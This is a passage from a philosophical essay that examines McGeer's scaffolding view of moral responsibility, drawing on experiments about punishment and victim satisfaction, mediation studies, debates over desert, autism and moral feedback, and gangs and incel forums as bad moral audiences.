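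Most participants then had a chance to punish the partner by reducing its pay. Some of those who did so heard nothing back, and the rest got a message in which the partner admitted being greedy. In some messages the partner saw nothing wrong with its greed, and in others it now saw why the greed was wrong. Punishers were satisfied, and agreed that everyone had got what they deserved, only when the partner saw why it had been wrong. The other punishers were no more satisfied than participants who had never had the chance to punish.

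This supports McGeer's claim that people who blame want a particular kind of answer. They also seem to know that they want it. Earlier research had found that people misjudge how satisfying punishment will be, but Funk and colleagues found that participants predicted their satisfaction accurately when they knew whether the offender would respond. These findings don't show that punishment improves offenders. The partner in the anagram experiment was a scripted program, so the experiment couldn't test whether offenders become fairer, and the students would have felt the same way even if real offenders never changed.

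The experiment also couldn't separate the effect of punishing from the effect of the partner's change of heart, because only people who had punished were told of a change. Hechler, Funk and Kessler (2023), in *Not revenge, but change is sweet*, varied the two independently in three studies with 824 participants. Victims were more satisfied that justice had been done when the offender changed, and this effect was about the same whether or not they had punished. Punishment alone made victims feel more powerful in the second study, but not in the third.

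McGeer can welcome this result, because victims apparently cared more about the offender's answer than about making him suffer. But it weakens the case for punishment as a step in the exchange. If your friend rang to apologise before you had said a word, you might be just as satisfied as if you had made her suffer first. The studies don't show whether she would have apologised without your anger, and McGeer's theory depends on the answer.

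Other experiments have found the same preference. In *Does suffering suffice?*, 881 people rated how just an outcome was when an offender was happy, neutral or unhappy, and either had or hadn't changed morally. The average rating was 6.27 when the offender was happy and had changed, and 5.61 when the offender was unhappy and hadn't. Moral change raised the average by 1.06 to 1.34 points, depending on the offender's mood. Making the offender unhappy instead of happy raised it by at most 0.68. *Revenge enables reconciliation*, by Fischer, Twardawski and colleagues, found that a message of moral change had stronger positive effects than one meant to restore the victim's sense of power. These results are evidence of what people hope for from offenders, not of better conduct or greater sensitivity to reasons.

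### How people respond to being punished

People also expect blame to work without a penalty. In the experiments in *Punishment*, a cognitive science paper, people expected a punishment that sends a message but carries no penalty to be as effective as one that carries a penalty. They also expected offenders to learn more when the message was easy to work out. If they are right, your angry phone call might do as much good as a fine. But the experiments measured only people's expectations, which may be wrong.

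In *Making sense of punishment*, de Vel-Palumbo, Twardawski and Gollwitzer (2023) ran four studies, with 1,189 participants, on how people respond to being punished. They suspected that punished people look for the motive behind a punishment and respond to it as much as to the penalty. For example, an offender might think a judge wants to restore his place in the community, hurt him, protect her own authority, or act on behalf of the victim or society at large.

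The researchers first surveyed people whom a court official or the police had recently punished face to face. A second study used imaginary cases to test whether the way someone delivers a punishment changes the motive people see in it. The last two studies varied the apparent motive directly, one with imaginary cases and the other with an economic game. When the punisher was respectful, people were more likely to think she wanted to repair the relationship and less likely to think she was spiteful or self-serving. People who thought she wanted to repair the relationship had more cooperative attitudes and behaved better than those who saw spite or self-interest, and better even than those who thought she was acting for the victim's benefit.

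This fits McGeer's idea that blame works partly by showing offenders that others haven't given up on them. In his 1989 theory of reintegrative shaming, the criminologist John Braithwaite made the related prediction that offenders are less likely to reoffend if others disapprove of the act respectfully than if others treat them as outcasts.

But most of these measures concern attitudes and intentions, and the economic game comes closest to showing better conduct. The main comparison is between punishments with different apparent motives, so it doesn't show that punishing people does more good than leaving them alone. It also doesn't show that people become more sensitive to reasons. Someone may behave better after a respectful punishment because he is relieved that the group still wants him, without thinking any differently about what he did.

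The results also give reason for caution about exchanges in which the blamed person disputes the blame. *Towards a more inclusive and effective paradigm for achieving criminal justice*, a summary of related research from CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, reports that people who saw spite or self-interest behind a punishment became defensive, hostile towards those who had punished them, and less willing to change. McGeer is probably right that a defensive reply can show sensitivity to norms, but it may also be a sign that the exchange is going badly. A person who answers with indignation won't necessarily calm down and learn something.

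### Offenders who meet their victims

Victim-offender mediation resembles McGeer's exchange more closely than any of these experiments. The victim and offender discuss the crime with a trained mediator and try to agree on how the offender can repair the damage. Jonas, Zebel and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychological Impact of Participation in Victim-Offender Mediation on Offenders*, studied 86 Dutch offenders, more than half of them in cases of violence or assault. Fifty-five went through mediation, and the other 31 went only through the courts, in 27 cases because the victim had declined to meet them.

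The offenders filled in questionnaires when the process began and again six to eight weeks after the meeting, or after learning that there would be none. Those who had met their victims took more responsibility for the crime, had more empathy for the victim, and felt more guilt and shame. They were also more inclined to see the crime as a moral failure and felt less awkward about meeting the victim again. An offender who can imagine the attack from his victim's side may be better able to see why he shouldn't attack anyone else, so these results are some evidence of greater sensitivity to reasons, which most of the other studies don't try to measure.

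The evidence is tentative, as Jonas and colleagues acknowledge. They couldn't assign offenders to mediation at random. Most offenders in the court group had been willing to take part, which strengthens the comparison, but victims may have been more likely to refuse when the crime was worse or the offender seemed insincere. Only 37 offenders completed both questionnaires. They were also reporting their own feelings, and an offender who has just apologised to his victim may know what answers are expected of a remorseful person.

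The study didn't measure reoffending. Several earlier studies found that offenders who go through mediation are less likely to reoffend, which is evidence of better conduct. Critics reply that mediation is voluntary and may attract people who were already less likely to reoffend. Jonas and colleagues cite research which found that this explains part of the difference but not all of it, so mediation itself seems to do some good. These findings don't show whether the offenders behaved better because they had become more sensitive to their victims' interests. Random assignment would deal with self-selection, but researchers would still have to follow the same offenders after the meeting and measure both their sensitivity to their victims' interests and their later conduct.

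Jonas and colleagues also describe earlier research suggesting that mediation can support people who have already begun to leave crime, though it doesn't always prompt them to begin. This fits McGeer's theory that blame strengthens a capacity the offender already has to some degree. But it is risky to draw conclusions about ordinary blame from mediation. Dutch mediators talk to each side separately first, and bring them together only if they think a conversation would help both. This screens out many conversations that would have gone badly, while ordinary blame, such as an angry phone call about a missed lift, has no such screening.

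## Can blame that aims at improvement be deserved?

Even if better studies showed that blame makes most people more sensitive to moral reasons, the friend who left you waiting outside the hospital could still ask whether she deserved your angry phone call. Blame could benefit her without being deserved, just as a vaccination benefits people but isn't something they deserve for breaking a promise. In *Scaffolding Agency*, McGeer treats answering this question as a requirement for a theory of responsibility.

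### The pessimists' test

Strawson's pessimists complained that the optimist could show why blame is useful but not why anyone deserves it. McGeer thinks they were right to ask for an account of desert. On her reading, Strawson wanted a theory that explains how an act can be to someone's credit or discredit without appealing to a special power to cause one's own choices. She rejects conventionalism and the dispositional analysis because neither explains this. Conventionalism fails because the rats of Autun didn't deserve a trial, whatever the local norms were. The dispositional analysis fails because a person who breaks a promise because of a glitch seems to deserve sympathy.

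McGeer makes the test easier than some pessimists would. They might insist that nobody deserves blame unless she is the ultimate source of her own choices, and then no theory without the special power could pass. McGeer assumes that we can separate this demand from the ordinary thought that what someone did counts against her, and that "more sensible pessimists might settle for less".

McGeer objects that philosophers usually ask whether blame is deserved by looking at one past act, how it came about and which other options were open at the time. She asks instead whether a person whose capacity to respond to reasons can grow deserves attitudes that urge them to do better, and the feedback they need to develop and keep that capacity. McGeer thinks they do, because this capacity is part of what makes them a person, and we fail to respect them as one if we withhold what it depends on. Defenders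 of retribution often say that giving wrongdoers what they deserve respects them as persons. McGeer agrees, but she thinks this respect consists in supporting their capacity to respond to reasons.

The idea is attractive if you imagine the alternative. Your friend's acquaintances might all notice that she lets people down, say nothing, and quietly stop asking her for anything. She would avoid any angry phone calls, but they would have given up on her, and she could reasonably feel that they owed her more.

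### "You could have done otherwise"

When people blame someone, they often tell her that she could have done otherwise, which seems to bring the discussion back to the past act. Libertarians take this to mean that she had the power to originate a different choice, and dispositionalists take it to mean that she would have chosen differently in most situations like this one. McGeer takes it as a claim about a skill that comes in degrees and improves with work. You say it because your friend broke her promise, but you are also concerned with what else she might do, including what "she can be brought to achieve, if only by our encouragement and insistence".

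McGeer thinks the words are also an exhortation. People rarely say them as a neutral report of what was possible. You are telling your friend that she has what it takes, since otherwise you wouldn't bother to criticize her. Like McGeer and Pettit's evocative reports, the words can help make themselves true, but here the emphasis is on how a person develops over time.

This reading has trouble with claims about what someone could have done. If you tell a first-year student of Russian that he could have translated a Chekhov story last night, you are wrong, even if he will be able to do it in five years. He was able to acquire the skill, but he didn't have enough of it last night. McGeer's reading works when the agent already has a good deal of the skill, as your friend presumably does with promises. It works much less well for people who have barely begun to develop the skill, although they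 may have the most potential to improve.

### Has McGeer changed the subject?

A pessimist will probably object that he asked whether your friend deserves blame for what she did, and McGeer answered that she deserves help. Derk Pereboom's notion of basic desert makes the complaint more precise. Someone deserves blame in the basic sense if she deserves it just because she knowingly did wrong, regardless of the good effects of blaming her or any agreement people might make about when to blame one another.

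Pereboom doubts that anyone deserves blame in this sense. In *Moral Responsibility Reconsidered*, Caruso and Pereboom explain that some sceptics think basic desert is incoherent or impossible, while others think it makes sense but believe our best philosophical and scientific theories give us compelling reasons to deny that we have it. They often argue that we lack the control over our actions that basic desert requires.

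On McGeer's account, when your friend deserves blame, the people around her owe her something. She could then decline it, just as you can decline useful feedback on your cooking that you deserve. But in ordinary blame your friend has something to answer for, and she can't cancel your complaint by saying that she is happy with her character as it is.

Pereboom could also accept most of what McGeer says. He denies that anyone basically deserves blame, but in other work he defends a kind of blame that consists in moral protest, and he justifies it by its power to reform wrongdoers, protect people and repair relationships. If he can also agree that people deserve exhortation, then McGeer hasn't established the kind of desert the pessimist wanted.

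McGeer can reply that the act still matters in her theory. Your friend has the same capacity on days when she keeps her promises and deserves gratitude, but she deserves anger today because she broke one. Her capacity makes her a proper target of reactive attitudes in general, and what she did determines which attitude is fitting. This is a good reply, and it explains why deserved feedback isn't just advice. But it reintroduces the backward-looking judgement that McGeer hoped to replace. We still need to know why failing to come counts against your friend if she was not as sensitive to her promise as she might become.

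McGeer also suggests that ordinary judgements of desert may depend on whether people see an act as a one-off lapse or as a sign of how the person will keep behaving unless someone intervenes. This may be partly right, since we are often gentler with a reliable friend who lets us down once. But if a man with a spotless record betrays his business partner for money, most people would probably think he deserves a great deal of blame, even if they were sure he would never do it again. This judgement is hard to explain on a theory that ties desert to future improvement.

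One can also answer the pessimist by admitting the change and defending it. Jefferson (2019), in *Instrumentalism about Moral Responsibility Revisited*, holds a view close to McGeer's, on which a responsible agent is someone whose moral agency can develop or continue through being held responsible. She notes that Kelly McCormick, and also Michael McKenna and Pereboom, have discussed the charge that such theories change the meaning of "moral responsibility". She replies briefly that our intuitions about responsibility are unlikely to be consistent, so any worked-out theory will revise some of them, and we should ask whether the revision is a good one.

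Philosophers also dispute whether desert was ever the agreed subject of this field. *It's (almost) all about desert* identifies several basic disagreements that go back to Strawson's lecture, including whether someone has to deserve blame for it to be appropriate at all.

Jefferson can use this defence more easily than McGeer. McGeer rejected rival views because they don't fit our intuitions about desert, so she can't set the same intuitions aside when they count against her own. She has found something that people plausibly deserve, and it gives us a reason not to give up on them, but she hasn't shown that they deserve blame in the sense that made the question seem urgent.

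### The innocent and the promising

In 1961 the philosopher J. J. C. Smart compared a stupid boy with a lazy one. Threats and promises can influence whether the lazy boy does his homework, but not whether the stupid boy does, and Smart thought this was enough to make the lazy boy responsible. But if we blame people because it improves them, it isn't obvious why we should wait until they have done something wrong. Suppose a teacher accuses a pupil of copying an essay that he wrote himself. The rest of the class would be more careful not to copy, and he might be too.

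McGeer emphasizes feedback, and the teacher has given the boy false feedback, since the boy didn't fail to respond to any reason against copying. A shooting instructor who says "you missed" when the shot hit the target doesn't help her pupil and may make his aim worse. On McGeer's account, people deserve responses that help them track the reasons that apply to them, and a false accusation doesn't do this. The boy might still become more careful, but out of fear of another accusation, not because he has seen a reason he had overlooked.

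A similar reply answers part of the worry about proportion. A sensitive young trainee who is five minutes late might improve enormously after a ferocious telling-off, while an older manager who has bullied a colleague for months might hardly change. If expected benefit set the amount of blame, the trainee would get more than the manager. McGeer can say that the telling-off would falsely teach the trainee that lateness is a terrible offence.

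But accuracy doesn't settle how much blame people may have to put up with. The trainee's boss could accurately say that lateness is a minor fault, and repeat it every morning for a month because repetition works. Most of us would object that nobody deserves a month of this for being five minutes late. That objection is about the size of the offence, which we can't measure by asking McGeer's question about the person's capacity.

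Jefferson denies that people are responsible in proportion to how easily we can influence them, because children would then be more responsible than adults. In her view, responsibility depends on how far moral reasons can move someone. This criterion avoids ranking children above adults, but it doesn't determine how much blame a particular act deserves.

Jefferson worries more about people who have done something harmful but can't develop through being blamed. They are not responsible agents on her definition. But she also thinks the benefits of blame to bystanders and blamers help justify the practice. So it seems we might be justified in blaming someone who isn't responsible, as a tool for other people's moral development.

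She answers that only a responsible agent can be a fit target of blame, and that no benefit to others can outweigh this condition. She also doubts that others would benefit. She gives the example of severely autistic teenagers who cannot speak and who attack their families under stress. The families may need to restrain them, but treating them as fully blameworthy would show a lack of compassion and a misunderstanding of what moral agency requires, and it would hardly make anyone a better moral agent.

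The example is convincing, but as Jefferson acknowledges, whether anyone benefits is an empirical question, and a community could sometimes learn something from blaming the wrong person. The argument therefore depends mostly on the necessary condition. Jefferson defends it by pointing out that someone can judge responses to wrongdoing by their consequences without judging everything that way, so rights can limit whom we blame. This is reasonable, but a right not to be blamed when you are not blameworthy looks much like the old idea of desert, and the benefits of blame don't explain it. The limit is also harder to reconcile with the position McGeer attributes to Strawson, that good results ultimately decide which acts are right.

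### Rules inside a useful practice

Vargas deals with these cases by separating two levels of justification. The practice of praise and blame as a whole is justified by its effects on people's sensitivity to moral considerations. Particular acts of blame are justified by the practice's own rules about who is responsible and for what. Similarly, the rules of tennis exist partly because they make for a good game, but an umpire calls a ball out because it landed outside the line, even if calling it in would make the match more exciting.

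On this view, you can blame your friend for breaking her promise without asking whether it will help her. In a passage Jefferson quotes, Vargas allows that his indignation may sometimes fail to influence anyone in the proper way. It can still have a role "internal to the system of moral influence", because the system is more effective and stable when such attitudes are common. The rules protect the innocent pupil as long as they allow blame only for people who have done wrong.

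But the rules themselves need a justification. If we choose them for their effects, we might do better with a rule that allows an occasional false accusation, provided nobody finds out. Vargas can answer that other moral principles, such as fairness, limit which rules we may adopt. He designed his account so that people with different moral theories could accept it, and he thinks a follower of Kant could add Kantian limits. A Kantian might still worry that if blaming a particular offender does him no good and only helps to keep the system stable, we are using him merely as a means, which Kant forbids.

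According to Jefferson, McGeer has a different objection to Vargas. Vargas explains what makes someone a responsible agent separately from what justifies the practice of holding people responsible. The general usefulness of the practice might therefore justify holding someone responsible who doesn't meet Vargas's own conditions for responsibility. McGeer's theory leaves less room for this, since blame is supposed to support the capacity that makes someone a responsible agent. But Jefferson's worry about bystanders shows that once benefits to other people count, blame can again be justified for someone who isn't a responsible agent.

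In *Compatibilism and Truly Minimal Morality*, Quigley (2024) offers an evolutionary story on which backward-looking attitudes are "given" in human society, and argues that a cooperative society probably could not survive without the practices that go with them. This appeal to need is a stronger defence of blame as a whole than the claim that blame tends to make people better, since it doesn't depend on showing that offenders learn. But a pessimist can still say that we may need a practice that treats some people worse than they deserve.

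Vargas's two levels help most with offenders who will not benefit from blame, such as the man on his deathbed who understands exactly what he did. The rules can justify resenting him even though he will never act again. McGeer can say the same whenever she separates the reasons for having the practice from the reasons for blaming a particular person. Unlike Vargas's, her account of desert includes a reason to blame that concerns the offender's own good and not only the good of the system. This helps answer an offender who asks what the practice has to do with him, but it also invites the suspicion that we are trying to manage him.

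### "It's for your own good"

Suppose during the phone call your friend asks why you are so angry, and you tell her that your anger will help her become more reliable. She might fairly reply that she thought you were angry because she left you at the hospital. Darwall objects that usefulness is the wrong kind of reason for blame, and it can also feel like the wrong kind of reason to the person being blamed.

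The complaint is awkward for McGeer because she makes a similar one against the optimists. She thinks her view avoids it because the improvement comes through an exchange in which people treat each other as able to reason. You can't get your friend to see for herself why the promise mattered by bypassing her judgement. Your friend can also tell you that you are wrong, and you may have to concede, whereas someone who is merely managing her has no reason to treat her objections as anything but an obstacle.

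McGeer also argues that people respond especially well to demands that acknowledge their capacity to reason. So if your friend feels managed, your blame has probably gone wrong by McGeer's own standard. This is a practical reason to avoid a therapeutic tone, but it can't fully answer the complaint, since a clever manager could learn to sound respectful just because it works.

A better answer is to tell your friend the truth, which is that you are angry because she left you there. McGeer doesn't require you to be thinking about your friend's development, so your friend could learn all about the theory without concluding that your anger was a technique.

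McGeer's account of desert makes this answer a little harder to give, because it says your friend deserves support for her capacity. We expect parents and teachers to think this way about the people in their care. Between adults it can be presumptuous, and McGeer concedes that some people may feel that "encouragement and exhortation is for busybodies". She can reply that the feedback we owe one another is mutual, so nobody is permanently the teacher. That helps among friends but is less reassuring in a courtroom, where the judge doesn't expect the defendant to correct her character in return.

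### What happens to retribution?

The account of desert has its most practical consequences in the courtroom. Shaw (2024), in *Moral Responsibility Scepticism, Epistemic Considerations and Responsibility for Health*, explains that retributivists justify punishment by claiming that wrongdoers deserve to undergo some hardship for what they did. In a note to *Scaffolding Agency*, McGeer says that her skill-based account of responsibility undermines any rationale for retributive blame or punishment. She leaves the details to other papers, but this one contains the materials for an argument.

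A burglar would deserve to suffer for a burglary only if he were responsible, in a very strong sense, for failing to respond to the reasons against it. McGeer thinks the dispositional analysis makes such failures look like glitches, and she doesn't want to rely on a libertarian power. On her own theory, other people could help the burglar become more sensitive to the reasons he ignored. This gives them grounds to condemn what he did and demand that he do better, but it is hard to see how it could be a reason to make him suffer.

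If this is right, the state needs another justification for any hardship it imposes. It might imprison the burglar to protect other people, or because some hardship helps him take in what he did. It couldn't add a year to his sentence only because he deserved to suffer. Prison conditions that make people less responsive to moral reasons would also deprive them of something they deserve. The death penalty would be especially hard to defend, because it ends the development that McGeer thinks we owe it to people to support.

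A retributivist can answer that the burglar may deserve both help to become a better person and a term in prison. McGeer's account of the help he deserves doesn't rule out his deserving prison too. For that, she also needs to claim that nothing about the burglar could make him deserve to suffer, and her case for this depends on the hard problem. Someone who thinks that ill will is enough for blame, or who believes in libertarian freedom, can reject that claim. So McGeer's theory removes one possible basis for retribution, a dispositional capacity, but it doesn't refute retributivism in general.

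McGeer's position is also closer to some retributivists' than the word "undermines" suggests. The legal philosopher R. A. Duff, whom Shaw cites for one variety of retributivism, thinks that punishment should communicate the censure an offender deserves and try to bring him to repentance. McGeer could agree with much of this, but they would disagree about whether hardship is an appropriate part of the message. The evidence that victims care about an offender's change of heart whether or not they have punished him gives her some support.

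Ordinary opinion doesn't settle the matter. McGeer notes that some researchers think their experiments show that people are simply retributive, while her own work with Funk found that people care how offenders respond. The study of 881 people's judgements of justice gives some support to both sides, because people gave some weight to an offender's unhappiness but more to his moral change. If McGeer is right about desert, people should learn to give his unhappiness no weight.

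## Is responding to other people's approval the same as responding to moral reasons?

McGeer's account of desert assumes that blame supports people's capacity to respond to moral reasons. But blame might only make them better at keeping other people happy. The philosopher Dane Leigh Gogoshin raises this worry in *A Challenge for the Scaffolding View of Responsibility* and thinks the scaffolding view has no good answer to it.

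### The wrong reasons

Gogoshin asks whether the susceptibility to reactive attitudes that McGeer requires of responsible agents leads people to do the right things for the wrong reasons. A reconstruction of her argument might run:

1. On the scaffolding view, someone is sensitive enough to moral reasons to be responsible if other people's reactive attitudes can improve her conduct and she takes those attitudes as moral demands.
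2. Someone can meet this condition because she wants approval or is afraid of blame.
3. If she does the right thing from either of those motives, she isn't responding to the considerations that make it right.
4. So someone can meet the condition without being sensitive to moral reasons.
5. So the condition doesn't tell us what sensitivity to moral reasons is.

The third step relies on moral worth. An act has moral worth if the person who does it deserves moral credit for it, and on a common view she deserves credit only if she did it for the reasons that made it right. Kant's example is a shopkeeper who charges inexperienced customers a fair price because cheating them would be bad for business. His customers have no complaint, but he deserves no moral credit. It is hard to see why he would deserve any if he wanted his neighbours' good opinion instead of profit.

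In a 2025 dissertation, *From Moral Influence to Moral Autonomy*, Gogoshin calls the missing element moral autonomy, by which she means a direct sensitivity to moral considerations, regardless of how others will react. A morally autonomous person does the right thing because of what makes it right, not because others could blame her if she didn't.

### Two carers

Irene and Tom work in a nursing home, where they both look after a man with advanced dementia. He is frightened when people handle him quickly, and he can't tell anyone afterwards how they treated him. When the senior nurse is around, Irene and Tom both lift him slowly and explain what they are about to do. If she criticises either of them for rushing, they apologise and take more care. You could watch them for a month of day shifts and not see a difference.

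At night, when nobody checks, Irene still takes her time lifting the man, because he is just as frightened at three in the morning. Tom isn't cruel, but he hurries, because the man's fear never had much to do with how Tom lifted him.

Then a new manager arrives who thinks slow carers are lazy, and the other staff start to mock Irene for dawdling. Tom, who had been gentle because he wanted approval, now speeds up in the daytime too and becomes rough for the same reason. The criticism upsets Irene, but she carries on as before, because nobody has given her any reason to think the man is less frightened. Gogoshin points out that doing the right thing sometimes means going against other people's feedback.

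The new manager is a better test of Tom than the night shift, because many people who care about an old man's fear still take less trouble when they are tired and alone. In the invented figures that illustrated McGeer and Pettit's two kinds of sensitivity, even Ruth told the truth less often when she was certain nobody would find out. But Tom isn't lapsing when he follows the new manager, since he is as attentive to approval as ever. Even this test can mislead, since a conscientious beginner might speed up because she believes the manager knows better. You would have to see what she did once she learned that the manager was wrong.

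### What McGeer and Pettit can say

The most direct reply rejects the second step. McGeer requires people to experience reactive attitudes as moral address, and Tom may hear the nurse's criticism only as a sign that she is displeased. To meet McGeer's condition, he would have to be able to hear it as a claim about what he owes the old man, and to become more sensitive to that claim. If he can't, he isn't a responsible agent on her view. If he can but hasn't yet, he is a responsible agent with a poorly developed skill, which seems a reasonable description.

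Jefferson and Sifferd (2023), in *Responsible Agency and the Importance of Moral Audience*, give a similar reply on McGeer's behalf. They imagine a police officer, Jane, who knows the rules on the use of force but has begun to let her emotions decide how rough an arrest will be. Her department asks her to wear a body camera. Knowing that others may review her actions, she starts to consider again whether she could justify them to those people. After some months she may no longer need the camera, because she has become sensitive to the reasons themselves.

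Jane's story describes what happens when things go well. Another officer could wear a camera for just as long and learn only which holds look bad on film. Both officers' records would improve, and their supervisors might never notice the difference between them. So the example shows that concern for an audience can lead to moral sensitivity, but not that it usually does.

Gogoshin calls McGeer's answer nuanced and sophisticated, and agrees that it accounts for the social nature of moral knowledge and the fragility of moral motivation. She still thinks it fails, because McGeer redefines sensitivity to moral reasons to fit our practices of praise and blame. According to the dissertation, these practices directly target "our social-prudential sensitivities", roughly our concern for how we stand with other people and what they might do to us. Tom can apologise, change his behaviour and satisfy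 everyone who blamed him without attending to the old man's fear. If we call his response moral sensitivity because blame produces it, we overlook a capacity that Irene has and Tom may lack.

Gogoshin still thinks Tom is responsible. She thinks we should understand responsible agency in terms of what praise and blame do best, which is getting people to comply with norms. Susceptibility to praise and blame is enough for that, so it is appropriate to hold Tom responsible when he is rough. She proposes we accept that someone can be responsible in this sense without being genuinely sensitive to moral reasons. So she largely agrees with McGeer about what makes someone a responsible agent, but finds it less morally impressive than McGeer does.

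Accepting this would weaken McGeer's argument considerably. She says that people deserve blame because it supports a capacity that is part of what makes them persons. It is much less plausible that Tom deserves help in becoming more compliant.

The gap may be narrower than Gogoshin suggests, because how someone comes to a moral insight can differ from why they act on it. Suppose the old man's daughter is furious with Irene for talking about him as though he weren't in the room. Irene had never realised that this could humiliate him. She needed the daughter's anger to learn this, but she stops because it humiliates him, not to avoid more anger.

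Gogoshin can accept this example, since she thinks that sensitivity to feedback is necessary for responding to the full range of moral considerations. She still disagrees with McGeer, largely about how often blame affects people as it affected Irene. Gogoshin says that our practices don't reliably foster direct sensitivity to moral considerations, and that blame can even draw attention away from them. Someone whose boss has just shouted at him, for instance, may think mostly about the shouting. McGeer's view requires that blame affect people as it did Irene fairly often. Apart from the small Dutch study of mediation, the research on blame and punishment hardly measures this, so neither of them can be very confident.

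### People who miss the signals

If moral sensitivity depends on an audience, people who have trouble reading audiences should find it harder to be good. Jefferson and Sifferd test this against what we know about autistic people, who often find it difficult to anticipate or read the reactions of the non-autistic majority. They warn that the diagnosis covers people with very different minds, so no general statement will fit all of them.

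The evidence they cite goes against the prediction. Research reviews have found that autistic people are generally moral and law-abiding, and are not over-represented in criminal statistics. A meta-analysis found that autistic children can form secure attachments. In 2006, Leslie and colleagues found no significant difference in moral judgement between "high-functioning" autistic children and other children, and concluded that moral judgement may develop partly independently of the ability to understand other people's mental states. In a 2014 study by Li and colleagues, autistic children judged harming others more harshly than other children did, and were just as likely to cooperate. However, research in 2011 found that autistic people tend to give more weight than others do to the outcome of an act and less to the intention behind it.

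Much of this research is about children's judgements, and crime figures are a crude measure of how people treat one another. But none of it suggests that difficulty reading other people's reactions makes someone less moral.

Jefferson and Sifferd explain these findings by separating the information in feedback from the motivation it provides. In one of their examples, an autistic student is sorting his notes in a college library and misses the announcement that it is about to close. He doesn't notice the anxious looks of the librarian, who has to collect her children. When she points at the clock and asks whether he is almost finished, he doesn't realise that she is telling him to leave. He may care about her children but not know that he is keeping her from them, and somebody could tell him.

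Many autistic people use feedback when it is explicit. The actor Rick Glassman says he asks people to tell him if they think he is being weird, because he won't notice otherwise. Small children also learn most of their morality this way. Non-autistic people misread autistic people too, much as a German who is new to Britain may not notice a polite reproach. Jefferson and Sifferd conclude that both sides have to make an effort. A missed signal may excuse an autistic person on that occasion, but they think it would be disrespectful to exempt autistic people from responsibility altogether.

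None of this weakens McGeer's theory much. She requires only that someone can recognize other people's attitudes as moral demands, whether those attitudes are conveyed by a facial expression or a plain sentence.

Motivation raises a harder problem. Jefferson and Sifferd distinguish wanting approval from wanting to be able to justify yourself. You might divide your department's work in a way you know will annoy some colleagues, but still feel you owe them a division you can defend as fair. They suggest that autistic people generally want to be able to justify what they do, but may care less whether others approve of a particular decision. For example, a man might refuse to fly his family somewhere distant for a big birthday, even though his friends say it would be fine, because he thinks the flight would harm the environment and a birthday doesn't change that. Jefferson and Sifferd admit that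 their evidence is anecdotal, though it fits research showing that autistic people are less prone to some cognitive biases, such as being swayed by how someone frames a choice.

This distinction gives McGeer a better reply to Gogoshin. If you want to be able to justify yourself, you have to think about moral reasons, because they are what would justify you. Tom wants only approval, so he doesn't need to think about them. But the reply also makes the actual audience less important, because you can ask whether you could justify an act to people who will never hear about it, or who would be wrong to object.

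Jefferson and Sifferd propose that the scaffolding view should also include the consistent application of moral rules, which they think can matter at least as much as sensitivity to an audience. People first learn their rules from others, but a rule they have made their own can outweigh what the people around them say now. This is a bigger change than it may seem, because McGeer describes moral sensitivity as a skill that fades without feedback from others, whereas the man who won't book the flight maintains at least part of his sensitivity against the feedback he gets.

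Relying on rules can also bring back a version of Gogoshin's problem. In a 2008 paper, McGeer worried that much apparently moral behaviour among autistic people might come from a need to follow the rules they have been taught, even though they don't share others' understanding of what the rules are for. Such a person would do the right thing for a reason other than what makes it right, as Tom does. Jefferson and Sifferd reject this description of autistic people, and they are supported by evidence that autistic people care about others as much as anyone else does. But the worry is a fair one about rule-following in general. Rules protect you from a bad audience only if they are good rules and you understand them well enough to see when one doesn't apply.

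### Who decides who is responsible?

Holroyd, who defended a version of the scaffolding view against Vargas, has also criticised some theories in Strawson's tradition for serving neurodivergent people (those whose minds work differently from the majority's) badly. *Strawsonian Responsibility and the Capacities Criterion* (2025), a conference talk, reports Holroyd's argument against the conventionalist view that a community's practices determine what it is to be responsible. If a community treats people with certain diagnoses as fit only for management and treatment, a conventionalist cannot say that the community has made a mistake. Holroyd thinks Strawsonians need tools for identifying and addressing oppressive norms in these practices.

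McGeer discusses the comparison between being responsible and being fashionable in order to reject conventionalism, and her complaint about it is much like Holroyd's. The court at Autun treated rats as responsible when they weren't, and a community can also fail to recognise people who are responsible. The talk presents the comparison as McGeer's expansion of Strawson's idea, so a listener could easily make the mistake of thinking that Holroyd's criticism applies to her.

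Part of the criticism still applies to McGeer. If people have often misjudged neurodivergent people, we are worse at detecting responsible agents than she thinks. Her test, co-reactivity, could encourage the same mistake. An autistic woman who listens to an angry complaint, says nothing and goes home to think about it may look as though she hasn't taken it in. The talk criticizes philosophers for speculating about the agency of neurodivergent people instead of asking them about it, and it seems McGeer should ask them too.

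### Gangs and forums

Jefferson and Sifferd also worry about audiences with bad values. People who call climate change a serious moral problem may take several flights a year because their friends do, and in some circles tax evasion is normal. Jefferson, Heinrichs and Sifferd examine more extreme cases in *Scaffolding Bad Moral Agents*. They discuss American street gangs and online communities of incels, mostly young men who call themselves involuntarily celibate and often reinforce one another's hatred of women. They argue that these groups change both what their members recognise as a moral reason and which reasons move them to act.

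A gang changes what its members notice mostly by separating insiders from outsiders. It forbids members to steal from one another, but may require them to steal from outsiders on its behalf. It may condemn violence against a member unless the leaders have approved it, but accept violence against a rival. It also treats an attack on one member as an attack on everyone. So a member who hears that a rival has beaten up his friend will see a reason to retaliate, and may not see the harm he would do to the rival as a reason against it. Jefferson and colleagues compare this to psychopathy, except that the gang member's insensitivity is selective and the people around him keep reinforcing it.

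The gang also affects what he does about the reasons he still notices. Many gangs beat new members as an initiation, and some beat those who want to leave. Gang colours, symbols and meetings give members pride and belonging, and the gang may also be their main source of income and protection. A member who sees that the rival is a frightened boy would still have to spare him in front of everyone whose respect he wants. He may also have little contact with anyone who would tell him he was right to do so, since gangs can discourage such contact.

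Members of incel communities call attractive men "Chads" and women "femoids", a word that makes women sound less than human. Many believe that instinct drives women to seek only attractive men, and that women can't care about anyone else. A man who comes to see women this way is less likely to notice that he has hurt one.

Other forum members share his anger, which also encourages him to act on it, if only by posting abuse. In one survey, about 70% of incels said they felt they belonged in their community, and about 75% felt understood. But very few incels spend most of their time on the forums, and most never commit a crime. They usually still deal with women in ordinary life and hear other points of view. Jefferson and colleagues therefore think gangs undermine moral sensitivity more than incel forums do.

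The effects of these groups are hard to separate from the traits of the people who join them. Incels in particular seek out their forums, and many presumably arrive already resentful. Gang members who stay longer identify more strongly with the gang, but they may have stayed because they identified with it. Still, it would be surprising if years among people who admire retaliation made no difference to what someone notices.

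The gang also fits McGeer's description of moral development uncomfortably well. Its members resent disloyalty. A member who runs away from a fight may feel guilty and apologise, and the others may forgive him once he has proved himself. They treat him as someone who owes them something and can do better next time. Their responses make him more sensitive to what they count as reasons, which is how scaffolding is supposed to work.

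### What makes an audience bad?

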